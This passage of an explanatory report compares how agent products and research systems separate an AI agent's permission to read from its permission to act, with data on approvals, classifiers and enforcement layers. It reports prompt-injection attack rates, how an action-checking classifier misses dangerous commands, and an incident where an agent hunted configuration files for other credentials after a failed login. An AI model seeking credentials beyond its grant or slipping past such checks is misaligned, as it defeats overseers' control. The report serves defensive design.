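When Parker's article was published on 8 December 2025, Google had not finished building this separation. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. It limited the agent to relevant sites but couldn't mark a site as read-only. Parker described this version as a starting point that Google would adjust.

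The user doesn't fill in either list. Users can share a page with the agent, follow a log of its steps, and pause it or take over. Chrome also asks for confirmation at certain points, some of which concern information. The agent needs permission before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those with banking or medical information, even just to read it. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, and tries to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

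Permissions set per website are coarse. Webmail is normally a single site, so an agent with permission to act there could click "quarantine", "delete" or "send". The confirmations can separate sending from the rest, but only if the browser recognises what each click will do.

### Snowflake's restricted sessions

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, added similar limits in October 2026. Agents on Snowflake normally have the same privileges as the person using them. If a manager can delete a table of sales records, the manager's agent can too, even if the manager asked only for a chart.

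Snowflake's new limits, called restricted session scopes, let an administrator list the privileges an agent may use and where it may use them. In Snowflake's example, the agent can read data across the account but write only in a database set aside for testing. The example also blocks the role that unmasks personal details, so an agent could study customers' spending without seeing their names, even when the person it works for is allowed to see both.

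An administrator can use scopes to restrict an agent's reading as precisely as its writing, by limiting the agent to particular databases or parts of them. A ready-made scope lets agents read and analyse everything the user can, but change nothing.

Administrators can apply a scope to all agents on an account or to one person's agents. In Snowflake's own assistant, CoCo, users can add a scope to a single session. A scope can only remove privileges, and a user's choice can only narrow what the administrator has allowed. This is better than a default that users can override, because an employee in a hurry can't use a scope to give an agent more power.

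Scopes control what an agent is permitted to do, while other settings control whether it needs approval. Snowflake suggests that a developer with full administrative powers set a session to read-only before turning off approvals in CoCo. The agent can then search without interruption because there is little to approve. The restriction covers only sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's, including those of outside agents that identify themselves. An outside agent that logged in as an ordinary user would presumably keep all of that user's privileges.

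### The settings compared

The table shows the defaults for interactive use. The Chrome column describes the full design, but the first version had only one list of sites.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of documentation** | September and November 2026 | June and July 2026 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
| **Unit of permission** | A tool or command, with rules for particular files | A file, folder or web domain | A website | A privilege on a database or the whole account |
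| **Default for reading** | Free, with one question at the first read outside the working folder | Free for files; web search uses stored pages | Only sites relevant to the task | Whatever the user may read |
| **Default for acting** | Free for edits in the working folder; a second model checks most other actions | Free in the workspace; asks before editing elsewhere | Only some of those sites, with confirmation for purchases and messages | Whatever the user may change |
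| **Network access** | Mostly subject to the second model's review | Off for commands, unless the user approves | Only through approved sites | Scopes don't cover it |
| **Who can change the setting** | The user, within the administrator's limits | The user, within the administrator's limits | Mainly the browser, for each task | The administrator; users can only narrow it |

### Is reading simply on?

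By default, Claude Code and Codex can read most local files, and their menus of modes don't make it obvious that this can be restricted. Users can restrict access to information by writing rules. Codex profiles, Snowflake scopes and Claude Code's deny rules can all block particular data while leaving the agent free to act elsewhere. These products therefore offer separate settings, the first sense of independence, to anyone prepared to write the rules.

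Users have finer control over where an agent may read than over when it must ask before reading, although Claude Code asks about its first outside read and Chrome asks for confirmation on sensitive sites. For actions, users can choose whether the agent asks every time, asks at a boundary, asks another model or never asks. Reading lacks similar settings partly because an agent that needed permission for every file would be slower than searching by hand. But a user could reasonably want an agent to ask before it opens a hundredth mailbox, and a rule about which folders it may read doesn't make it ask.

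Autonomy over information and autonomy over action are also hard to separate for shell commands and network access. A single command can search a folder and delete what it finds. A permitted web domain can both supply a page and receive an upload, and Codex's domain rules offer only "allow" or "deny". A product can confidently call a setting "read-only" when it controls a file or a database table, because reading and writing are distinct operations there. When the agent runs commands or uses the web, the product has to judge each request.

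### What people allow in practice

The most detailed public figures on how much autonomy people grant agents come from Anthropic and cover only its own models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) analyses interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

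That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after 20. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

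Claude Code's default mode already allowed it to read local files without approval, so these rates of automatic approval mainly measure autonomy over action. Claude still often paused for information, stopping to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of sampled cases and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, compared with 11% for approval before an action. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the categories overlap, since a request for a password may be a step towards either reading or changing something.

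The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was under 25 minutes in early October 2025 and rose to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is a poor measure of how much autonomy people grant, because a faster model finishes the same unsupervised work sooner.

Among the tool calls from customers' own agents, 80% appeared to come from an agent with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. About 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, or roughly 8,000 calls in the sample. Claude made these judgements from the context of each call, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true share with a human involved is therefore probably lower than 73%, although customers may also review an agent's work somewhere that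 Anthropic can't see.

The study also had Claude score groups of similar calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records, which only reads data, scored 4.4 for risk, while installing fixes on live web applications, which changes a working system, scored 3.6. Anthropic describes the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and some of the calls may have been tests. There is only one score for autonomy, so the data can't show whether customers grant more autonomy for gathering information than for acting. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and agents that make many small calls count for more than agents that make a few important ones.

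Later figures suggest that many people had already stopped approving every step before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule to let shell commands run without approval, and 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

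Many of those rules allow more than the people who write them may realise. For example, a rule that lets Claude run any Python program lets it do almost anything a shell command could, including deleting files and sending data. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command, and auto mode ignores them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may give plans more thought because they come up less often and explain what the agent intends. They may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it seems unsafe. And the 97% approval rate for individual requests can't show how many people had stopped reading them, since 97% of the requests may have been harmless. Still, the difference gives some support to plan mode, which lets the agent investigate freely and asks the user for one considered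 decision instead of many quick ones.

Anthropic published these figures to explain a change to its own product, and it doesn't say how many users most of them are based on. The change also makes future figures harder to interpret. In February, people who ran Claude Code without manual approvals had usually chosen to give the agent more autonomy, but now they may just not have changed the default.

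Snowflake reports that many customers who tested its restricted scopes before release started with read-only access, watched what their agents did, and then wrote a more specific scope. Several settled on letting agents read everywhere but write only in one test database. Snowflake gives no numbers, and customers who volunteer to test a security feature are probably more cautious than most.

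## What makes a permission hold while the agent runs?

A permission holds only if something other than the model can refuse the agent's request. The settings in Claude Code or Codex record what a user wants, but the limit has to take effect between the model's output and the file, mailbox or website it would change. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it.

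Suppose an administrator wants to let the searching phishing agent read every mailbox but require approval before it deletes anything. The table lists seven places to enforce that limit, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Place | What stops a deletion | Can it tell reading from acting? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model chooses not to request one | Only as well as the model understands the instruction | Anything the model does by mistake or after a prompt injection |
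| List of tools | The model has no deletion tool to call | Yes, unless one tool does both | Harmful uses of the tools that remain |
| Policy check on each call | The harness finds no rule that allows it | Yes, if the tool's name and details show the difference | Effects hidden inside a tool or script |
| Credential | The agent's login doesn't cover deletion | Yes, if the service grants the two rights separately | Misuse of granted rights, and other credentials the agent finds |
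| Receiving system's access rules | The mail server refuses | Usually, because it carries out the operation | Flaws in the system, and what happens to data after a permitted read |
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer refuses to change the files | Yes for local files, no for remote services | Changes on other computers |
| Network boundary | The request never reaches the mail server | Mostly no, because it sees destinations | Harm through a permitted destination |

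The order reflects how little each place depends on the model behaving well, but the strongest limits are not always the most precise. A network boundary can cut the agent off from the mail server completely. If it allows the connection, though, it usually can't tell a request to read a message from a request to delete one, while the mail server can. An administrator therefore needs several of these limits at once.

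### Instructions and tool lists

An instruction is the simplest limit to write and the only one that can easily express a wish such as "leave personal messages alone". South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that instructions alone are too unreliable to enforce a limit, because terms such as "private emails" are ambiguous and an attacker can mislead the model. They suggest having a model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. A person still has to notice any mistake in the translation.

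Businesses have the same problem when they connect agents to their accounts. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion piece by an executive at the invoicing-software company Basware, says that "instructions are not a control". Basware has an interest in selling more controlled systems, but the point doesn't depend on its products.

Removing the deletion tool is more reliable, since the harness won't run a tool it doesn't have. But a more general tool can have the same effect as the one removed. If the phishing agent can run shell commands on the server that stores the mail, it can use them to delete messages.

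### How software decides that something is a read

Every web request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove something. The 2022 version of HTTP, the standard for these requests, defines a method as "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe by this definition.

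The definition covers what the client requests, but the server may do more. The standard requires site owners to prevent safe requests from carrying out unsafe actions, for example through a web address ending in "do=delete", but a badly built site may allow them anyway. A harness that allows only GET requests also blocks some harmless reading, because many sites' search forms use POST, the usual method for submitting data.

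A read-only database role is more dependable because the database enforces it. An administrator can allow a role to select data but not to insert, update or delete it. But in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the author of a stored function can make it run with its owner's rights. A query that selects data can call such a function, which may then change a table that the role itself can't change. Someone therefore has to check which functions the role can call.

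Agents often reach such systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes MCP "resources" as read-only sources that the application controls and "tools" as functions that the model calls to perform actions. A function that searches a mailbox is also a tool, so this distinction doesn't separate reading from acting.

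The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author add annotations, including "read-only" and "destructive". If the author leaves them out, the tool is assumed to be able to make changes, possibly destructive ones. But the annotations are defined as hints, and under the protocol, software that connects to a tool should not trust them unless it trusts the server they come from. A careless author could mark a deletion tool as read-only, and the protocol would not stop it from deleting.

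Signing a tool's definition only partly solves this, because a signed definition can still be wrong. In ETDI, which Zhou and Zhang describe, providers sign each version of a tool's definition and declare the permissions it needs. An administrator can then check who wrote the definition and whether anyone has altered it.

Shell commands are the hardest to classify because a small addition can turn a read into a write. Take `find`, a standard command for locating files, on a server where the folder `mail` holds the company's messages:

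- `find mail -name "*invoice*"` lists every file with "invoice" in its name.
- `find mail -name "*invoice*" -delete` deletes those files.
- `find mail -delete -name "*invoice*"` tries to delete everything in the folder. The command works from left to right, so it reaches the deletion before it checks the name.
- `find mail -name "*invoice*" > report.txt` deletes no mail but replaces whatever was in `report.txt`.

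A rule that allows any command beginning with `find` allows all four. Banning `-delete` would stop two of them, but `find` can also start other programs, including one that deletes files. The operating system can block deletions without interpreting the command. If the agent's process has read-only access to the mail folder, both deletions fail however the agent writes them.

### Checking every tool call

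A policy check can be much more precise than a list of tools because it also examines the details of each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

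One rule could let the phishing agent read any message, and another could let it quarantine message 812. If the agent tries to delete a message, Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Nobody wants to write a new policy for every task, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Those proposals are risky because an attacker may have written what the agent just read, so ordinary software compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

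A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is an expansion, and needs approval, if the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. Suppose the policy allows the agent to quarantine messages 812 and 813. Dropping 813 narrows the policy. Replacing 813 with 814 leaves the number of permitted calls the same, but is an expansion because the old policy did not allow the agent to quarantine 814.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, and on a second benchmark, ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents lost little of their usefulness. Filtering the list of tools before the agent started did worse on both security and usefulness. If a task needs the email tool, a filter has to leave it available to the attacker too,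 whereas Progent can restrict who receives the email.

In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, the software approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The result therefore depended on GPT-4o writing sensible policies, not on Progent's guarantee. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced them to zero. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

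*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's results might lead the model to loosen the policy. Comparing the old and new policies reveals such a change, but this helps only if someone then rejects it. The paper's other objection, that Progent can't prevent attacks on what the agent writes to its user, still stands. Shi and colleagues accept this limit, and also exclude from Progent's scope attacks that need only the tool calls the task already requires.

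For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the agent kept broad autonomy over information and the policies mainly limited its actions. The results are good evidence that this arrangement can work against attacks that need a harmful tool call, but they don't show whether restrictions on reading work.

Checking calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations. The phishing agent may have permission to read the payroll mailbox and to notify staff, but it should not put payroll details in a notification. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that keep a history of calls and apply rules to the whole sequence, and information-flow labels serve the same purpose. The history-based systems can only use events they observe, so they may miss a script that reads and sends data in a single call.

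### Credentials for the agent

A harness can check only the requests that pass through it. Another program with the same password could delete messages without going through Progent, so the service needs its own way to check what the agent may do.

Agents often use their user's login, which gives them all the user's rights. South notes that services then record the agent's actions as if the user had performed them. After a mistaken deletion, nobody could tell from the mail server's log whether the administrator or the agent was responsible.

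South and colleagues propose giving the service three tokens, which are signed digital passes. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and records what the user has authorised, how long the authorisation lasts and how to cancel it. The service checks that the three belong together and refuses anything outside the authorised scope. In one of their examples, an agent that gathers inventory data has a read-only credential, so the service rejects any attempt to write data. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people already use to let one online service access another. The paper reports no tests of the proposal.

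A user also shouldn't be able to give an agent more rights than the user has. *Delegation Rights* (2026) limits an agent to actions that fall within both the user's existing privileges and the user's authorisation:

agent's rights = user's rights ∩ rights granted to the agent

The symbol ∩ means "the overlap of". An administrator's agent might end up with these rights:

| Operation | Administrator's right | Grant to the agent | Agent's right |
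|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff mailboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the chief executive's mailbox | No | Yes | No |
| Quarantine a message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a message | Yes | No | No |

This rule applies to reading as much as to acting. If the phishing agent had its own account with access to every mailbox and answered any employee's questions, employees could learn what was in mail they had no right to open. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. That is difficult when an agent works in a group chat whose members have different rights, and South found no widely used protocol for such agents.

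Grants can carry conditions too. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network.

When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should get no more rights than the first. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lists reading, transforming, transmitting and delegating as separate operations, and a new grant can remove operations, data or destinations but never add any. A phishing agent with the right to read, transform and delegate could ask a helper to summarise ten messages, but it couldn't let the helper send the summary anywhere, because it has no right to transmit. Separating these operations makes clear whether an agent that receives data may also pass it on, which an ordinary "read" permission often doesn't.

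Companies would struggle to use such limits with one another today. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a NIST project and industry guidance both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a serious obstacle. A supplier's mail system may be unable to check what an agent three steps down the chain is allowed to do.

An agent's freedom to read can also increase what it can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. An agent failed to log in partway through a task, then searched settings and configuration files for other credentials. Reading those files changed nothing, but a password in one of them could have given the agent rights that nobody meant it to have.

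The safest remedy is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. An intermediary can hold the real credential and give the agent only a reference to it. *AI Identity* notes that a thief who obtained the reference couldn't use it, and that an administrator could cancel the agent's access by cancelling the reference.

### The receiving system, the sandbox and the network

The system that carries out an operation is usually the best place to check what the operation does. TechRadar gives the example of an agent that may read a supplier's record while processing an invoice but may not change the supplier's bank details. The finance system enforces this limit and passes the case to a person if the agent attempts a change. Text in an invoice cannot change the agent's rights in that system.

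This protection works only if the system has no way around it, and the Medicare portal had one. It also works less well for agents that use a browser. South warns that agents that click and type on a screen bypass the controls developers built into programming interfaces. If the phishing agent uses webmail through the administrator's session, the server receives the same request whether the agent or the administrator clicks "delete".

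A sandbox enforces limits on everything the agent's process does on one computer, including what its scripts do. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide MCP tools, so a tool with a false read-only annotation still can't write where the sandbox forbids it. But a sandbox may not distinguish between changes that have different effects. If a mail program keeps a whole mailbox in one file, marking a message as read and deleting it both change that file, so a rule that allows the first also allows the second.

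A network boundary has even less information, because encryption normally hides everything about a request except its destination. The boundary therefore can't distinguish fetching a page from submitting data. Some systems inspect requests before encryption, as ceLLMate does inside the browser, according to Zhou and Zhang. These systems can distinguish methods such as GET and DELETE, but they still rely on each site using the methods properly. A network boundary mainly limits where data can go after the agent has read it. If the agent can reach only the company's mail server, a hostile message can't make it upload a mailbox to an attacker's website, although the agent might still email the contents through the permitted server.

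### How often people approve

An approval gate combines a strong limit with a weak one. The harness makes the agent wait for approval, and the model can't skip that step. The weak limit is the person's review, which stops a dangerous request only if the person notices the danger.

Programmers approve almost all of Claude Code's permission requests. The acceptance rate was 93% in Anthropic's original account of auto mode and 97% by August 2026, as reported with the change of default. These rates alone can't show approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many.

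Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals.

Testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the acceptance rate, because testers should have refused every one of these requests. The result may exaggerate the problem, since testers had no code or data of their own to protect. A programmer working on a live system might read requests more carefully.

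South expects requests to grow into the thousands as people use more agents. Asking at a better moment may help a little. An existing standard, CIBA, can send a request describing the action to the user's phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. TechRadar recommends giving reviewers the reason for each request and enough time to consider it. Neither source tests whether this makes people catch more mistakes.

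An approval also needs to cover exactly what will happen. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation and a separate custodian, which holds the credentials, carries it out. The phishing agent wouldn't need a lasting right to delete anything, and if an administrator approved deleting message 812, the agent couldn't use that approval to delete message 813.

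### Replacing the person with a classifier

The second model that checks actions in auto mode is a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that it can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. The classifier is supposed to judge a command by its likely effect, so it treats a chain of commands as one action and examines any script the agent has written before letting it run.

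A fast first check flags any action that might be dangerous. The classifier then reasons about the flagged actions in more detail and allows those it classifies as acceptable. Anthropic's original account gives each stage's error rates on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases | Data theft allowed, from 1,000 synthetic cases |
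|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column gives false-positive rates and the other two give false-negative rates. The second check corrects about 95% of the first check's false alarms, but it releases about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first check had caught. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be very frustrating for programmers.

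The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, because it comes from real cases in which Claude went further than its user wanted. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

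In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, and 110 got past both. Requiring both to approve would therefore have blocked 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. People who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than these testers, but the experiment didn't test that.

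Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, created synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks, including attacks Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so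 this test could show only a small benefit from the classifier. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running computer systems, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% or used to estimate how often auto mode fails in normal work.

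Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, so many of the risky changes in that test never reached the classifier. If an administrator put the company's exported mail in the phishing agent's working folder, the agent could alter messages without anyone's approval, however good the classifier was. Giving the agent read-only access to the folder would prevent this.

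## How should the two levels be chosen for a task?

An organisation can decide how freely an agent may act by comparing the harm its mistakes could do with the effort of having a person check for them. It can decide how freely the agent may read in the same way, but the two levels can differ because nobody can take information back once the wrong person has seen it. For this reason, limiting what an agent can open is often better than having someone approve each thing it opens.

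### ExxonMobil's capability and permission levels

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), the oil company ExxonMobil set out a procedure for choosing an agent's level. Each system gets a capability level (C1 to C5) for what it can do and an allowed level (A1 to A5) for what the company lets it do.

| | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do | The person's part |
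|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | Carry out one limited task when a person calls it | Does the work, using the system |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Advise | Decides and carries out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Carry out tasks with several steps | Supervises |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Work towards a goal without approval for each step | Sets the goal and limits, and handles exceptions |
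| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make and carry out decisions within set policies | Sets the policies |

Reviewers choose the allowed level in four steps:

1. They assess the capability of the whole system, because several agents may be able to do more together than any of them can alone.
2. They treat the capability level as a ceiling, so a C4 system can't go above A4.
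3. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. This depends on the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. If the risk is too high, they lower the allowed level and ask again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

The choice of levels depends mostly on the risk test, but the paper doesn't provide one. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires and suggests that other companies use their own.

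The ceiling also works badly for simple software. A fixed mail filter only recognises patterns, so it is C1 and limited to A1, where it would run only when a person called it. But companies let such filters run unattended because the filters are predictable. ExxonMobil accepts elsewhere in the paper that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with the ceiling.

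One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to specialist agents that look for gaps, read job logs and start repairs. The specialists are C3, but the whole system is C4 because it can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a series of steps. The company runs it at A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs. A bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power.

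ExxonMobil considers A3 acceptable partly because people can check the output against reliable data and reverse the repairs. But a reversible repair can still do lasting harm if an engineer makes a decision based on wrong sensor data before anyone corrects it. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and return it to A3 later without reassessing the system's capability.

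The allowed levels place advice (A2) below action (A3), so a mistake results in bad advice at A2 and an unwanted action at A3. The criteria of the four-stage model similarly favoured automating information handling before risky decisions.

This single ladder doesn't show how freely an agent reads. ExxonMobil's assistant for oil-field engineers writes and runs its own database queries, yet it is at A2, the same level as an assistant that would see only the reports an engineer gave it. The searching and confined phishing agents are both at A3 because that level covers actions that a person approves as well as reversible actions taken without approval.

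ExxonMobil keeps the oil-field assistant at A2 partly because people can't check its conclusions against an independent record. The company also argues that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but this is harder without such a record. The assistant draws on about 20,000 field reports a year, and an engineer who had to reread the relevant ones each time would gain little from using it. The engineer has to use their own judgement to catch whatever the system's automatic checks miss.

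*Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes a similar ladder for US government agencies. The ladder starts with reading approved information and giving advice, then moves to reversible actions and finally to consequential ones. Tsipursky also suggests an "authority statement" for each system that lists its credentials, the data and networks it can reach, and what it may do without approval. Such a statement would describe the two phishing agents better than their shared level does.

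### When is an approval worth its cost?

A simple calculation can help with the risk test. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *p* the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *C* the cost of an uncaught error.

Without review, the average loss per action is *p* × *C*. With review, the organisation pays *r* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is *r* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *C*. Review is cheaper when:

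*r* < *p* × *q* × *C*

The right-hand side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose reviewing one of the phishing agent's requests costs 0.5, 2% of its removals are wrong, and an administrator catches 70% of the errors. As in the earlier example, deleting a good message costs 50 and quarantining one costs 5.

| Action | Loss prevented by a review | Cost of a review | Is approval worthwhile? |
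|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.02 × 0.7 × 50 = 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Quarantine | 0.02 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.07 | 0.50 | No |

Over 1,000 deletions, review reduces the total cost from 1,000 to 800. Over 1,000 quarantines, it raises the total from 100 to 530.

With these figures, requiring approval for deletions stops being worthwhile if the agent's error rate falls below about 1.4%, or if the administrator catches fewer than half of the errors. A lower error rate may justify giving the agent more freedom, but an inattentive reviewer is a reason to improve the review or to use a quarantine instead of deletion. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If administrators caught errors at that rate, reviewing a deletion would prevent an average loss of 0.14.

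### What the calculation leaves out

Rare disasters are easy to miss when estimating these figures. Suppose one deletion in 100,000 destroys an archive, a loss of 100,000. This adds 1 to the average loss per deletion, as much as all the ordinary errors together. But an administrator who checked the last 10,000 deletions would have about a 90% chance of finding no such case, and would then probably leave the risk out of the estimate. An organisation may also refuse to accept a small chance of ruin, whatever the average loss. A login that can't delete archives would be a better safeguard against such a disaster than a reviewer.

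The calculation also treats errors as independent, although an agent may repeat the same mistake many times. If the phishing agent misjudges a supplier, it may propose deleting all 200 of that supplier's messages. An administrator who accepts its reasoning about the first will probably accept it about the rest, so the review may catch all 200 errors or none. Losing every invoice from one supplier could also cost far more than 200 times the loss of one. Limiting removals per hour would reduce the damage, as would requiring approval before the agent first removes mail from a known supplier.

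Reviewers get tired, so *q* falls as they receive more requests. Suppose the company also requires approval for quarantines, which are low-risk, and the extra requests reduce the share of errors the administrator catches from 70% to 40%. Reviewing a deletion then prevents an average loss of 0.4, which is less than the review costs, so requiring approval for deletions is no longer worthwhile, even though they are high-risk.

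A reviewer may also reject a correct action. If leaving a malicious message in a mailbox does 100 units of harm, wrongly rejecting one correct deletion in 500 adds an average of about 0.2 units per request, which cancels the entire benefit of reviewing deletions in this example.

### The same calculation for reading

For reading, *C* is the harm done by exposing something the agent shouldn't have seen or passed on. An administrator can restore a quarantined message but can't make an employee forget a colleague's salary, so a bad read can do much more harm than a bad quarantine.

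Suppose 1% of searches in the payroll mailbox would expose something harmful, causing an average loss of 1,000. If an administrator would stop 70% of the harmful searches, requiring approval prevents an average loss of 7 per search, ten times as much as for a deletion. In an ordinary mailbox, where the chance might be 0.1% and the average loss 100, approval prevents a loss of only 0.07 per search, the same as for a quarantine. These figures are invented, but they show why an organisation shouldn't decide what needs approval based only on whether the agent is reading or acting.

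Reviewers are probably worse at judging reads than deletions. An administrator can look at a message before approving its deletion but has to approve a search before anyone knows what it will find. Approving reads one at a time also does little to prevent harm that comes from combining them, as with the agent that worked out colleagues' salaries. If an administrator would recognise only 4% of harmful payroll searches, approval would prevent an average loss of 0.4 and would not be worthwhile even for payroll searches.

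Blocking the agent from the payroll mailbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but the agent would then miss attacks on payroll staff. As a compromise, an administrator could approve the scope of a search. For example, the agent could ask to search the payroll mailbox for messages from one sender over the past week. The administrator can judge that request fairly easily, and ordinary software can enforce its limits.

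### What official and industry guidance recommends

Singapore's framework and the guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, treat reading and acting differently. NIST has raised the question of whether to do so but hasn't settled it, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't make the distinction.

Singapore's guidance is the most detailed of the four. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. Companies don't have to follow it, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

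IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the tools and systems it can use, whether for reading or writing. It illustrates the distinction with four versions of a programming agent. One can search and read any file but can't change anything. Another can list the files in a folder but needs approval to read one.

IMDA also distinguishes reading from acting in its list of risk factors. The possible impact is greater if an agent can change data, and greater still if the change is hard to reverse. Access to sensitive data also increases the impact, even for an agent that only reads, and a memory that lasts between sessions adds to the risk. Access to outside systems appears twice in the list, because the agent can leak data to them and encounter hostile instructions in them. But IMDA considers reversibility only for changes to data and systems, so the list doesn't make clear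 that a disclosure is irreversible too.

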